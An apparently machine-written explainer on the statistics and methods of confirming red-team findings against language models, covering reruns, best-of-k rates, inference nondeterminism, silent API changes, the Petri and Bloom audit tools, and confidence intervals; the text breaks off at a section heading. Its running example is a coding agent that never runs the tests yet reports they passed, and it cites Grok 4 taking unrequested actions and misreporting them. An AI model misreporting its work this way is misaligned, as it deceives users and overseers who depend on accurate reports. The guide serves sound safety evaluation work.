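# Confirming Red-Team Findings on a Limited Query Budget

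## What does it mean to reproduce a red-team finding?

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it misbehave. With a language model, the tester, who may be a person or a second model, sends prompts or builds invented scenarios and watches for behavior the developer would not want, such as helping with a crime, leaking private data or lying to the user. Testers usually reach the model through an API (application programming interface), a paid service that lets a program send text to the model and get text back. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word, and set a rate limit on how many requests or tokens a customer may send in a given time.

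A language model produces its answer one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. When a setting called the temperature is close to zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token, and at higher temperatures it picks other tokens more often. Two identical requests can therefore return different answers, and a behaviour that appeared once may not appear again.

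Suppose the target model (the model under test) is working as an agent that can call tools such as a file editor and a command line. Its task is to fix a bug and run the project's tests. In one session, it edits the code, never runs the tests, and then tells the user that they all passed. The tester has seen this once, so it is a finding, meaning a behaviour that someone saw at least once during red teaming and thinks may matter. The example is hypothetical but plausible. In the automated audits in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), xAI's Grok 4 repeatedly took actions nobody had requested and then gave a false account of them.

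In its engineering notes on evaluating agents, Anthropic calls each attempt at a task a trial and the complete record of that attempt a transcript. It runs several trials per task because outputs vary. A judge, either a person or a model, decides whether a transcript shows the behaviour. The harness is the code that sends the prompts, simulates the tools, retries failed calls and records the results. The occurrence rate, p, is the probability that one trial of a stated prompt, under stated settings, shows the behaviour.

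Work on a finding has three stages. In discovery, the tester changes prompts freely and follows hunches to find something new. In confirmation, the investigator decides in advance on the prompt, the settings, the number of trials and what counts as an occurrence, then runs fresh trials. In deeper analysis, the investigator looks for the cause, which can take weeks. All three stages draw on the same allowance of requests, so every rerun of the bug-fixing scenario leaves the tester one fewer request for looking for something else.

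### Five kinds of reproduction

Investigators say that a finding "reproduced" after quite different kinds of checks. The five main kinds range from weak to strong, and the stronger ones show that the result holds with less of the original set-up in place.

The weakest kind of reproduction sends nothing to the target model. The investigator asks the same judge, another judge or a colleague to score the saved transcript again. For the bug-fixing agent, that means searching the log for any command that ran the tests. If there is none, and the log is complete, the agent did make a false report on that occasion. Sometimes this is enough. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) notes that red teaming often serves as an "existence proof", with no attempt to measure anything. But the transcript records only one event, so rescoring it, even ten times, gives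 no information about whether the agent would do it again.

Rerunning the same prompt produces new events and is the check that estimates p directly. For example, three false reports in thirty reruns give an estimate of 10%. Everything the model receives has to stay the same, including the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the conversation), the tool descriptions and the files. If a second model plays the user, its messages will vary from run to run unless the investigator freezes them. Reruns also repeat any mistakes in the original setup. If the harness drops the test command from the log, it will do so in all thirty reruns, and the repeated result will reflect a bug in the investigator's code rather than the model's behavior.

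Reruns also can't rule out that the behaviour depends on one odd phrase in the prompt. To test for this, the investigator creates variants by renaming the project, changing the programming language, or making the user more hurried or more polite. If the false report appears at similar rates across the variants, the finding applies to a type of situation. If only the original wording triggers it, the finding is still real but much narrower than it looked. Variants usually share a harness and a judge with the original, so a fault in either one would affect them too.

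A second investigator can avoid repeating faults in the original setup by rebuilding the scenario from a written description of the behaviour, with new code, new simulated tools and a different judge. If the behaviour reappears, a harness bug is an unlikely explanation, because both investigators would have had to make the same mistake or rely on the same faulty software library. A failure is harder to interpret, because the original finding may have been an artefact or the description may have left out a detail that mattered, such as a test suite so slow that the agent gave up on it.

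Reproducing a finding on another model, or another version of the same one, supports the widest claim. If agents from three developers all report tests they never ran, the cause is probably something their training has in common. Unlike the other checks, though, this one doesn't test the agent that produced the original finding. If the next version never misreports a test, that result doesn't show whether the old version did, and an investigator who treats it as a failed replication will discard true findings.

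### One trial, or at least one success in k

People often confuse two quantities that can be estimated from counts of successes. One is the occurrence rate p, the chance of success in a single trial. The other is the best-of-k rate, the chance of at least one success in k trials. If the trials are independent and p is constant, the chance that all k fail is (1 − p)^k, so the best-of-k rate is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

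With p = 0.1 and k = 25, the chance of 25 failures is 0.9^25, about 7%, and the best-of-25 rate is about 93%. So "the agent falsely reports tests 10% of the time" and "the false report appears 93% of the time" can describe the same agent. The gap depends on both numbers:

| Occurrence rate p | At least one in 5 trials | At least one in 25 | At least one in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
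| 5% | 23% | 72% | 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 67% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

At k = 25, doubling p from 10% to 20% barely changes the best-of-k rate, so this rate can hide a large difference between two prompts. It can also make a rare behaviour look common.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an old open-weight model from Meta, 100 times each in the original wording, at a temperature of 0.8. In the study's main benchmark, the same unaltered requests had a success rate of zero on this model. When a request counted as a success if any of its 100 responses passed, the rate was 100% under a keyword judge, which only checks that refusal phrases are absent, and 50% under a model judge with written scoring criteria. Some responses were incoherent or off topic, so the 100% figure reflects the keyword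 judge more than the model. The 50% figure also needs some caution, because the judge had 100 chances to make a mistake on each request. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that the formula may not hold when attempts build on one another or when requests differ in difficulty.

The right quantity depends on how the agent is used. For a developer who asks it to fix one bug, the chance of a false report is p. A company whose agent fixes 25 bugs a day faces the best-of-25 rate, and with p = 0.1 it will get at least one false report on most days. An attacker who can retry at will also cares about best-of-k, which is why Nguyen and colleagues treat a single refusal as weak evidence of safety. Reporting one quantity under the name of the other is an error, and so is giving a best-of-k rate without k.

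The attack success rate, the share of attempts or prompts that count as successful under a study's own rules, is also ambiguous. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) distinguishes between the success rate of many different attacks run once each and that of a single attack run m times with no chat history. The first rate describes the collection of attacks, so an investigator who already has a finding needs the second, which comes from repeated runs of the one prompt.

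### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues ask when a difference between two attack success rates supports a claim that one system is safer, or one attack stronger, than another. They treat a measured rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which is fixed by the set of goals, the test conditions and the definition of success. Two rates are comparable, in their view, if the underlying probabilities are quantities that it makes sense to compare (conceptual coherence) and the measured rates are valid measurements of them (measurement validity). They liken a breach of conceptual coherence, which a larger sample cannot fix, to comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one.

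Their main example is a 2023 comparison of two attack methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The 89% method drew 392 responses per prompt, eight under each of 49 sampling settings, and a scoring model picked the best one for the judge. The 31% method drew one response per prompt. For any prompt with an occurrence rate of at least 1%, 392 independent attempts give at least a 98% chance of one or more successes. So the published gap could have come largely from counting the best of 392 responses for one method and a single response for the other.

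Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses to each of 100 prompts under each of the 49 settings, on two sizes of Llama 2. The average one-trial rate stayed near 20% under almost all settings, except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature because the success rates of individual prompts changed. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others moved from practically zero to slightly above it, and a small chance on each try becomes a much larger chance of at least one success in 49 tries. For example, if one of ten prompts always works and the other nine never do, the average rate and the best-of-25 rate are both 10%. If each of the ten prompts instead works 10% of the time, the average is still 10%, but the expected best-of-25 rate is 93%.

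Counting rules can even reverse the ranking of two attacks. When Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on the model Vicuna, one led by 32 percentage points under the original settings but trailed by 50 after they changed the number of responses and the arrangement of the search. Because they made both changes together, their experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed.

Either the prompts or the judge can make a measurement invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a published set of ten prompts on forbidden political activities and judged that complying would clearly break the provider's policy for only one; they considered seven borderline and two harmless. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes, and FPR the share of failures that it marks as successes. The expected measured rate is then TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).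 In their worked example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge's TPR and FPR differ between the systems.

The paper is about comparing systems and attacks, but testers can make the same mistake when confirming a finding. A tester might see the false test report in one of forty different discovery scenarios, and then in three of thirty reruns of the scenario that produced it. These rates, 2.5% and 10%, don't show an increase, because the first covers a varied set of scenarios and the second covers only the one the tester picked because it had already worked.

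### Petri explores, Bloom measures

Anthropic has built two open-source tools, one for discovery and one for measurement. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced the first, in which an investigator writes a seed instruction, a plain-language description of a scenario to test. For the running example, the instruction might be to ask for a bug fix, supply a slow test command, and see what the model claims afterwards. An auditor model then writes the system prompt, declares the tools and plays the user. When the target model calls a tool, the auditor makes up the result, and no real code runs. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains the most distinctive feature, rollback, which lets the auditor return the conversation to an earlier point and try another approach. The auditor remembers the abandoned branch, but the target model does not. At the end, a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to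 10 on a list of behaviours and cites the messages that support each score. It also rates the audit itself, for instance on how plausible the scenario was, and Meridian Labs advises checking those ratings before trusting the others.

Rollback helps an auditor find a behaviour but makes it harder to count how often the behaviour occurs. An audit in which the auditor backed up six times to find a better approach is closer to a best-of-k search than to a single trial. Averages over many seeds are also hard to interpret, because many of the seeds aren't meant to elicit the behaviour in question. Anthropic therefore treats the scores as useful for comparisons but rarely as absolute measures.

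Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe the second tool in *Bloom*. They recommend using Petri first to discover instances of a behaviour, then Bloom to measure how widespread it is. Bloom starts from a behaviour the researcher has already specified and works in four stages. One agent writes a detailed account of the behaviour, and another turns it into scenarios. A third runs the scenarios against the target model, playing the user and simulating the tools, and a judge scores the transcripts. The main metric is the elicitation rate, the share of runs that score at least 7 out of 10. The published benchmarks used three suites of 100 distinct runs each for every combination of model and behaviour. The scenarios depend on the configuration file, so Gupta and colleagues ask users to cite that file with any result. They also checked how stable the scores are and how well judges agree with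 human labels.

Of the five kinds of reproduction, a standard Bloom suite tests variants, because each run uses a different scenario. Its elicitation rate therefore doesn't measure how often the original prompt produces the behaviour. The agent that plays the user is also trying to bring the behaviour out, and in the original version of Bloom it could stop once it had succeeded. An elicitation rate of 20% for false test reports would not mean that the coding agent gives false reports in 20% of ordinary sessions. Bloom has a static single-turn mode for cases that need identical prompts across repetitions or models.

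The two tools have since moved closer together. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic transferred Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, in May 2026, alongside the release of version 3.0. Anthropic said the new version integrates Bloom, which tests chosen behaviours in depth, to complement Petri's broader coverage. *Petri Bloom*, Meridian Labs' documentation for the combined tool, describes separate controls for several kinds of reproduction. "Epochs" rerun the same scenario, "variations" make one small change to it, and "sweeps" repeat the evaluation on other target models. Rollback is off by default.

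When an investigator asks for five epochs, the software combines the five scores into one. By default it takes the mean, but it can be set to keep the maximum, which gives a best-of-5 result from the same trials. The mean is an average severity on a ten-point scale, so to get an occurrence rate, the investigator must first convert each score to a yes or no.

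## Why does the same prompt give different results?

Estimating p from thirty reruns assumes that the draws are independent and that the system stays the same throughout, but a paid API guarantees neither. Reruns differ because the software picks tokens at random, which is the variation that p describes. They can also differ because the computed token probabilities vary slightly with server load, or because the provider has changed what it serves.

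### Random sampling and temperature

Before picking a token, the model gives every candidate a score called a logit. The software converts the logits into probabilities with the formula P(i) = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T), where z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature. Suppose the bug-fixing agent has just finished its edit and only two next tokens are plausible, one that starts a call to the test command and one that skips the tests and starts the final report. If the test call's logit is higher by 1, its probability is 73% at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and over 99.99% at T = 0.1. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

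An investigator who sets the temperature to 0 to remove noise therefore changes what the test measures. In this example, the agent skips the tests in 27% of sessions at T = 1 and practically never at T = 0. If the logits were swapped, it would skip them in 73% of sessions at T = 1 and practically always at T = 0. Confirmation runs should use the settings under which the finding matters, which are often the provider's defaults. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested whether refusing a large request makes a model more likely to grant a smaller one. Jordan set no temperature or other sampling parameter for any of the nine models, so each ran with its default settings, as it would for ordinary users.

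Low temperature doesn't remove bad behaviour either. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, sampled each safety prompt 100 times per temperature and found failures in about 5.5% of answers at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. These figures are averages over many prompts, so the rate for any single prompt could be higher or lower.

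### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output

Greedy decoding can return different text for the same prompt because the logits vary very slightly between runs on a busy server. These differences begin with rounding. Computers keep a fixed number of digits for each number and round after every addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits might add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230 after each 4, and the total is 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

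A language model computes its logits through many long sums. Each operation runs in a kernel, a small program for the graphics chip (GPU), and the server processes many customers' requests together in a batch. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) explains how the batch size affects the order of addition. With a large batch, each GPU core can add up a row of numbers alone. With a small batch, there are more cores than rows, so a fast kernel splits each row among several cores and then combines their partial sums. This changes the order of addition, which changes the last digits of the result. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which the customer can't see or control.

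Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, and Thinking Machines agree that the order of addition matters and that batch size can change the output. They differ on the role of the GPU's parallel threads. Yuan, Li and colleagues give a version of a popular explanation, that the threads may finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines considers this incomplete, because repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave bit-for-bit identical results, and the computation that produces the logits usually contains no step whose order depends on which core finishes first.

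These errors usually don't change which token is most likely, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one answer, while in another answer to the same question "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked a different word in each. Every later token depends on the text before it, so one changed token can make the rest of the two answers completely different. For an agent, the changed token might be the one that begins a tool call.

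Thinking Machines measured the effect by requesting 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman", each 1,000 tokens long, at temperature 0 from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. There were 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions had the same first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the company used kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. These kernels are slower, and a customer of a paid API can't install them. In a separate test on a smaller model, work that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version of the kernels and 42 with an improved one.

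A judge might score all 80 versions of the biography alike, so they don't show that a behaviour would come and go at temperature 0. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., NeurIPS 2025) gives more direct evidence because it scores answers as right or wrong. Yuan and colleagues ran four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding under 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. One was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before answering. Its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation across the set-ups of 9 percentage points in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and zero in FP32, a more precise 32-bit format.

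That set has only 30 problems, so a single changed answer moves accuracy by more than three points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation in BF16 was only about one point. Over 90% of the model's answers there diverged somewhere in their wording, compared with 2.2% in FP32, so most changes in wording didn't change the final result. The two models without long reasoning varied by less than two points even on the small set, perhaps because a shorter answer has fewer near-ties. The experiment compared different set-ups and didn't measure repeated calls to one API, but a provider that spreads its traffic over several kinds of hardware exposes its customers to similar differences.

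The evidence that rounding affects results is weaker when the model samples at an ordinary temperature. Yuan and colleagues also averaged 16 sampled runs of the 30 problems under each of six set-ups. In BF16, the reasoning model's average accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across the set-ups, which they attribute largely to limited precision. But random sampling alone would make averages over 16 runs vary by one or two points. With 64 runs, the standard deviation was lower in BF16 (0.4) than in FP32 (0.7), the opposite of what we would expect if rounding error were the cause. Rounding probably adds little to sampling noise in confirmation runs at ordinary temperatures.

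### When the provider changes the system

Results can shift much more when something changes behind the endpoint, the address and model name the requests go to. Some names refer to one fixed version, called a pinned snapshot, and others to whichever version is current. Eight of the nine names Jordan tested in August 2026 were unpinned, so a rerun of that study would measure whatever the providers are serving by then. Pinning helps, but the hardware, the serving software and the filters around the model can still change.

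Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes failures in that outer layer. From 5 August 2025, a routing fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but after a routine load-balancing change on 29 August, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. A separate fault occasionally gave high probability to tokens that rarely belonged, so an English answer might contain Thai characters, or a program an obvious syntax error. A third bug, in the step that finds the most likely tokens, returned wrong results only at certain batch sizes, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, and it began investigating only in late August, partly because the early complaints looked like normal variation in feedback.

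If a tester had caught the bug-fixing agent writing broken code that week, the output would have been real and might have recurred in a few reruns, but the cause would have been a misconfigured server.

Changes to hidden instructions can also change a model's answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents that year in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. The paper also suggests that providers may quietly serve compressed copies of a model to save money, or switch to a lighter model at peak hours. It offers no proof that any provider does so, and Anthropic states that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

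Safety filters outside the target model can also block a request or withhold a reply. Jordan logged the providers' blocks separately from the models' own refusals, and noted that Gemini's filter fails silently by returning an empty string. A harness that counts the empty string as a refusal attributes the filter's decision to the model, which distorts the refusal count.

### Repeats that are not independent

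Reruns can vary too little as well as too much. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, like any estimate of p from a simple count, assumes that trials are independent, but copies of the same reply are not independent.

Jordan ran each conversation ten times on each model. Each set of ten repeats, called a cell, has 45 possible pairs. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the final replies were byte-for-byte identical in 23.3% of pairs, and 68.9% of cells contained at least one duplicate. (A cell with five matching replies and five that all differ has 22% identical pairs.) The figures for GPT-5 mini were 6.9% and 31.7%, and every other model was below 0.7% of pairs. Jordan takes this as a sign that the default sampling is nearly deterministic. The other models gave hardly any duplicates on the same questions, although the questions called for a single pick and short answers match more easily than long ones.

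How much evidence a duplicate reply provides depends on how it arose. If the harness stored the first reply and returned copies of it, the target model ran only once, and thirty copies of a false test report count as one observation. An investigator who counted them as thirty would report an occurrence rate of 100% for a behaviour whose true rate might be 5%. Prompt caching, in which the provider reuses its processing of the input, doesn't cause this problem because the model still generates a new reply each time.

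If the model actually ran thirty times and took almost the same path each time, the trials are good evidence that p is close to 1 for that exact prompt under those settings, but they are little evidence about other wordings. After the first few trials, repeating the prompt uses as much of the query budget as testing a reworded scenario and adds much less information.

Statisticians describe this loss as a smaller effective sample size. If trials come in groups whose members resemble one another, n trials from a single group are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent trials for estimating the average across groups, where ρ is the correlation between two trials in the same group. With thirty trials and ρ = 0.2, the effective number is about four. Trials handled by the same server can form such a group. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a request had reached a wrong server, follow-ups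 would probably go there too. Thirty reruns sent within ten minutes might all come from one faulty server and agree perfectly. Spreading them over three days, in separate sessions, makes a shared fault less likely.

Jordan handled the duplicates by using the 60 questions, rather than the 600 conversations in each condition, as the units of every statistical test. An investigator who reruns one prompt likewise has only one unit, no matter how many trials they run.

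Broadwater checked for duplicates before estimating failure rates and found exactly 100 unique samples for every prompt at every temperature. If "unique" means distinct text, this is surprising at temperature 0, where Thinking Machines got only 80 distinct texts from 1,000 completions of a different model. If it means distinct records, the harness didn't log the same reply twice, but the model could still have produced the same text more than once. Counting distinct request identifiers and distinct texts separately avoids the ambiguity.

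### Testing for a silent change

Spreading reruns over several days makes them less alike, but it also gives the provider time to change something. Several recent methods are designed to detect such changes from outside. *You've Changed* (2025) compares ordinary output from two periods on features such as word count and the share of words longer than six characters. It uses a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A developer can apply this method to text collected in routine use.

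Some providers return log probabilities for tokens, which carry much more information per request. In the method of Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, the tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token and records the log probabilities of the top candidates. To compare two periods, the tester averages each candidate's log probability within each period and takes the mean absolute difference across candidates. The tester then runs a permutation test, shuffling the pooled samples between the periods many times and counting how often the difference is at least as large as the one observed.

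Chauvin and colleagues tracked this difference hourly on 189 endpoints for over four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked some of the providers about earlier cases, xAI and Fireworks didn't answer, and Lambda and Nebius wouldn't give details. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. It also needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

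*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) describes B3IT, a test for model changes that needs only the output text. It uses the same near-ties that make temperature 0 unstable. The tester first sends many very short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that don't always return the same first token. For these prompts, called border inputs, two or more tokens are nearly tied as the most likely, and even a tiny change in the model's weights can break the tie. The tester then samples five border inputs 50 times each as a reference. To check for a change later, the tester samples each of the five three more times and compares the token frequencies with the reference.

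The comparison uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of frequencies. If a prompt used to give two tokens equally often and now gives only one of them, the distance is 0.5. Three samples from an unchanged 50–50 prompt will all be the same token a quarter of the time, so using a single prompt would produce many false alarms. If the prompts are independent, this will happen on all five in only about one in a thousand checks.

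Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days with B3IT and found eight lasting changes, each with at least four steady days before and after it. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger model, Ministral-3-14B, on 29 January 2026. Anyone who tested a finding on that endpoint before the change and reran it afterwards would have tested two different models under the same name.

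Each check takes 15 requests of a few tokens, and hourly monitoring would have cost an average of 52 cents per endpoint per year. Setup is harder for a tester with a limited number of requests, because finding a border input took up to 1,500 requests on most services and the reference takes another 250. The search covered only inexpensive endpoints and found at least one border input on 78% of them. The test also fails on services that hide the start of the model's reasoning, because the tester never sees the first token.

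An alarm doesn't show that the change is related to the finding, since the provider may only have moved to a different GPU. A relevant change can also fail to trigger an alarm. For instance, a new filter on requests about weapons wouldn't change the reply to a random one-token prompt.

### Running old and new prompts side by side

Reference prompts that resemble the finding give a more relevant check. Suppose the tester saw the false test report once on Monday, and thirty reruns on Thursday produce none. The report may have been a rare event or an artefact, or the provider may have changed the system in between. Suppose the tester also ran another scenario thirty times in the same harness on Monday, and the agent asked permission before deleting a file in 18 of those runs. On Thursday, the tester can run that scenario again alongside the confirmation prompt, sending one of each in random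 order until both have thirty trials. The counts below are hypothetical.

| Old prompt on Thursday (Monday: 18 of 30) | False test report on Thursday | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 of 30 | 0 of 30 | No sign of a changed endpoint, so the finding was probably rare or an artefact |
| 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 | The endpoint has probably changed, and Monday's finding remains untested |
| 17 of 30 | 6 of 30 | The finding is confirmed, with no sign of a changed endpoint |
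| 5 of 30 | 6 of 30 | The finding holds on the current endpoint, whose results shouldn't be pooled with Monday's |

Interleaving matters because conditions can change during a session. If the tester ran all the old prompts in the morning and all the new ones in the afternoon, a load-balancing change at noon would affect only the new prompts. The old prompts would look steady, and the tester would wrongly dismiss the finding. Interleaved prompts run on roughly the same servers under roughly the same load. Interleaving also works for comparing a finding with its control condition, the scenario with the suspected cause removed.

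The most useful old prompts have occurrence rates near 50%, where a shift in either direction is easy to see. Even then, thirty trials on each day would miss a true shift of 25 percentage points about half the time, so similar results on both days rule out only a large change. Rerunning the old prompts also doubles the number of requests. A tester who doesn't have enough queries for that might run the one-token check before each session and use the old prompts only when that check suggests a change, at the risk of missing a change that affects only certain topics.

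If the judge is also a model behind an API, a change in the judge could shift the scores for both prompts and look like a change in the target model. The tester can check for this by having the judge rescore Monday's saved transcripts on Thursday.

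## How many confirmation runs are enough?

The number of confirmation runs needed depends on what the investigator wants to establish. Suppose the coding agent's true rate of false test reports is 20%. Fourteen fresh trials give a 95% chance of seeing at least one more false report, but estimating the rate to within five percentage points takes about 250. To test whether the slow test command causes the behaviour, the investigator could add a control condition in which the command is fast. If the false-report rate in the control condition is 2%, about 100 trials, half in each condition, give a good chance of detecting the difference.

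The original sighting doesn't count towards any of these totals, because the investigator picked the prompt after seeing it succeed.

### Does the behaviour recur?

If each trial independently has probability p of showing the behaviour, as scored by the judge, the chance of seeing it at least once in n trials is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Reaching a 95% chance takes n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) trials, rounded up, which is roughly 3/p when p is small.

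| Occurrence rate p | Trials for an 80% chance of a repeat | For 95% | For 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 20% | 8 | 14 | 21 |
| 10% | 16 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 32 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 161 | 299 | 459 |

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) proves the same formula for a different purpose, rerunning a task until at least one answer is correct. It notes that repetition is likely to produce a correct answer somewhere among the outputs, but that picking it out is a separate problem. Confirmation runs have the same limitation, since a repeat of the finding is no use if the judge doesn't recognise it.

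The investigator doesn't know p when choosing n. The first sighting hardly helps, because the observed rate for one prompt after one run can only be 0 or 1, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out. So the investigator has to choose the lowest rate that would matter and plan for it. If that rate is 5%, the plan is 59 trials. Even 59 misses wouldn't show that p is zero, and *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) gives the same warning about prompts that show no failures in a few samples.

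On average, an investigator needs fewer trials than the table lists, because they can stop at the first hit. With p = 10% and a plan of 29 trials, the average run takes between nine and ten. Stopping early doesn't weaken the confirmation, since later misses can't change the fact that the behaviour happened again, but it does bias the estimate of the rate. An investigator who always stops at the first hit and reports one divided by the number of trials will, on average, report 26% for a behaviour whose true rate is 10%.

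A single repeat is also weak evidence if something other than the reported behavior can produce hits. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of clean transcripts, then 29 trials of an agent that never misreports a test have a 44% chance of producing at least one hit.

### How often does it happen?

The natural estimate of p is the observed share p̂ = h/n, where h is the number of hits. Most textbooks put an interval around it with the formula p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). This normal-approximation interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations approximately follows a bell curve. With 3 hits in 10, the interval runs from 2% to 58%. With 1 in 10, it runs from −9% to 29%, although a rate can't be negative. With 0 in 10, its width is zero, although ten misses don't prove that the behaviour never happens.

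Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against this interval for samples of fewer than a few hundred. They simulated 80,000 data sets with known success rates, each containing 3, 10, 30 or 100 results, and counted how often different kinds of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 results, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed data thousands of times, also fell short. They don't dispute that the normal approximation works with thousands of observations, but they argue that better intervals are just as easy to compute, so nobody needs to guess how large a sample is large enough.

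The true rates in that simulation were spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the problem is worse for rare behaviours. If p is 5% and n is 10, the normal-approximation interval contains the true rate only 40% of the time, mostly because 60% of such samples have no hits. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) also found coverage that was sometimes far below 95% in simulations with 10 to 250 observations.

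Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. With z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

(h + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z × √(n p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4)/(n + z²).

For 3 hits in 10, z² is 3.84, so the centre is (3 + 1.92)/13.84, or 35.6%. The half-width is 1.96 × √(2.1 + 0.96)/13.84, or 24.8 points, so the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. As Anglin explains, the formula in effect adds about four imaginary observations, half hits and half misses, which keeps the interval from shrinking to zero width when every real trial misses. The Agresti–Coull interval is a shortcut that adds two hits and two misses and then applies the textbook formula, which turns 3 in 10 into 5 in 14 and gives 11% to 61%.

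A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the investigator believes about p before the runs. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, under which every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After h hits in n trials, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + h, 1 + n − h). For 3 hits in 10, it is Beta(4, 8), and the middle 95% spans 11% to 61%. The uniform prior isn't very realistic for a rare behaviour, since it puts half its weight on rates above 50%. Even after ten misses in ten trials, the mean of the updated distribution is 8%. Bowyer and colleagues keep it anyway, because a more specific prior is hard to justify and could bias the result.

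Both intervals narrow slowly. At an observed rate of 30%, the Wilson intervals are as follows.

| Hits and trials | 95% Wilson interval | Width in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% | 50 |
| 9 of 30 | 17% to 48% | 31 |
| 30 of 100 | 22% to 40% | 18 |
| 300 of 1,000 | 27% to 33% | 6 |

Once n is large, halving the interval's width takes about four times as many trials. Confirming a finding often doesn't require that precision. An investigator deciding whether a false test report deserves a closer look may only need to know that it isn't a one-in-a-thousand event, and 3 hits in 30, with an interval from 3% to 26%, is enough to show that.

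*TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of what a small sample can settle. The researchers measured how often tool-using agents ended a task in an erroneous state in ten trials per configuration, then extended four configurations to thirty. The counts below follow from the rates they report.

| Errors in 10 trials | 95% Wilson interval | Errors in 30 trials | 95% Wilson interval |
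| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 49% to 94% | 28 | 79% to 98% |
| 10 | 72% to 100% | 30 | 89% to 100% |
| 7 | 40% to 89% | 26 | 70% to 95% |
| 0 | 0% to 28% | 2 | 2% to 21% |

Ten trials were enough to separate the three configurations with high error rates from the one with a low rate, and none changed groups after more trials. Ten weren't enough to rank the three high ones, whose intervals overlap heavily, or to estimate any single rate well. One estimate rose from 70% to 87% after twenty more trials. Ten trials also didn't show that the low-rate configuration was free of errors. If its true rate is 2 in 30, ten trials will miss the behaviour about half the time. None of the four configurations began near 50%, where ten trials would have been least able to tell a high rate from a low one.

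### Is it more common than in a control condition?

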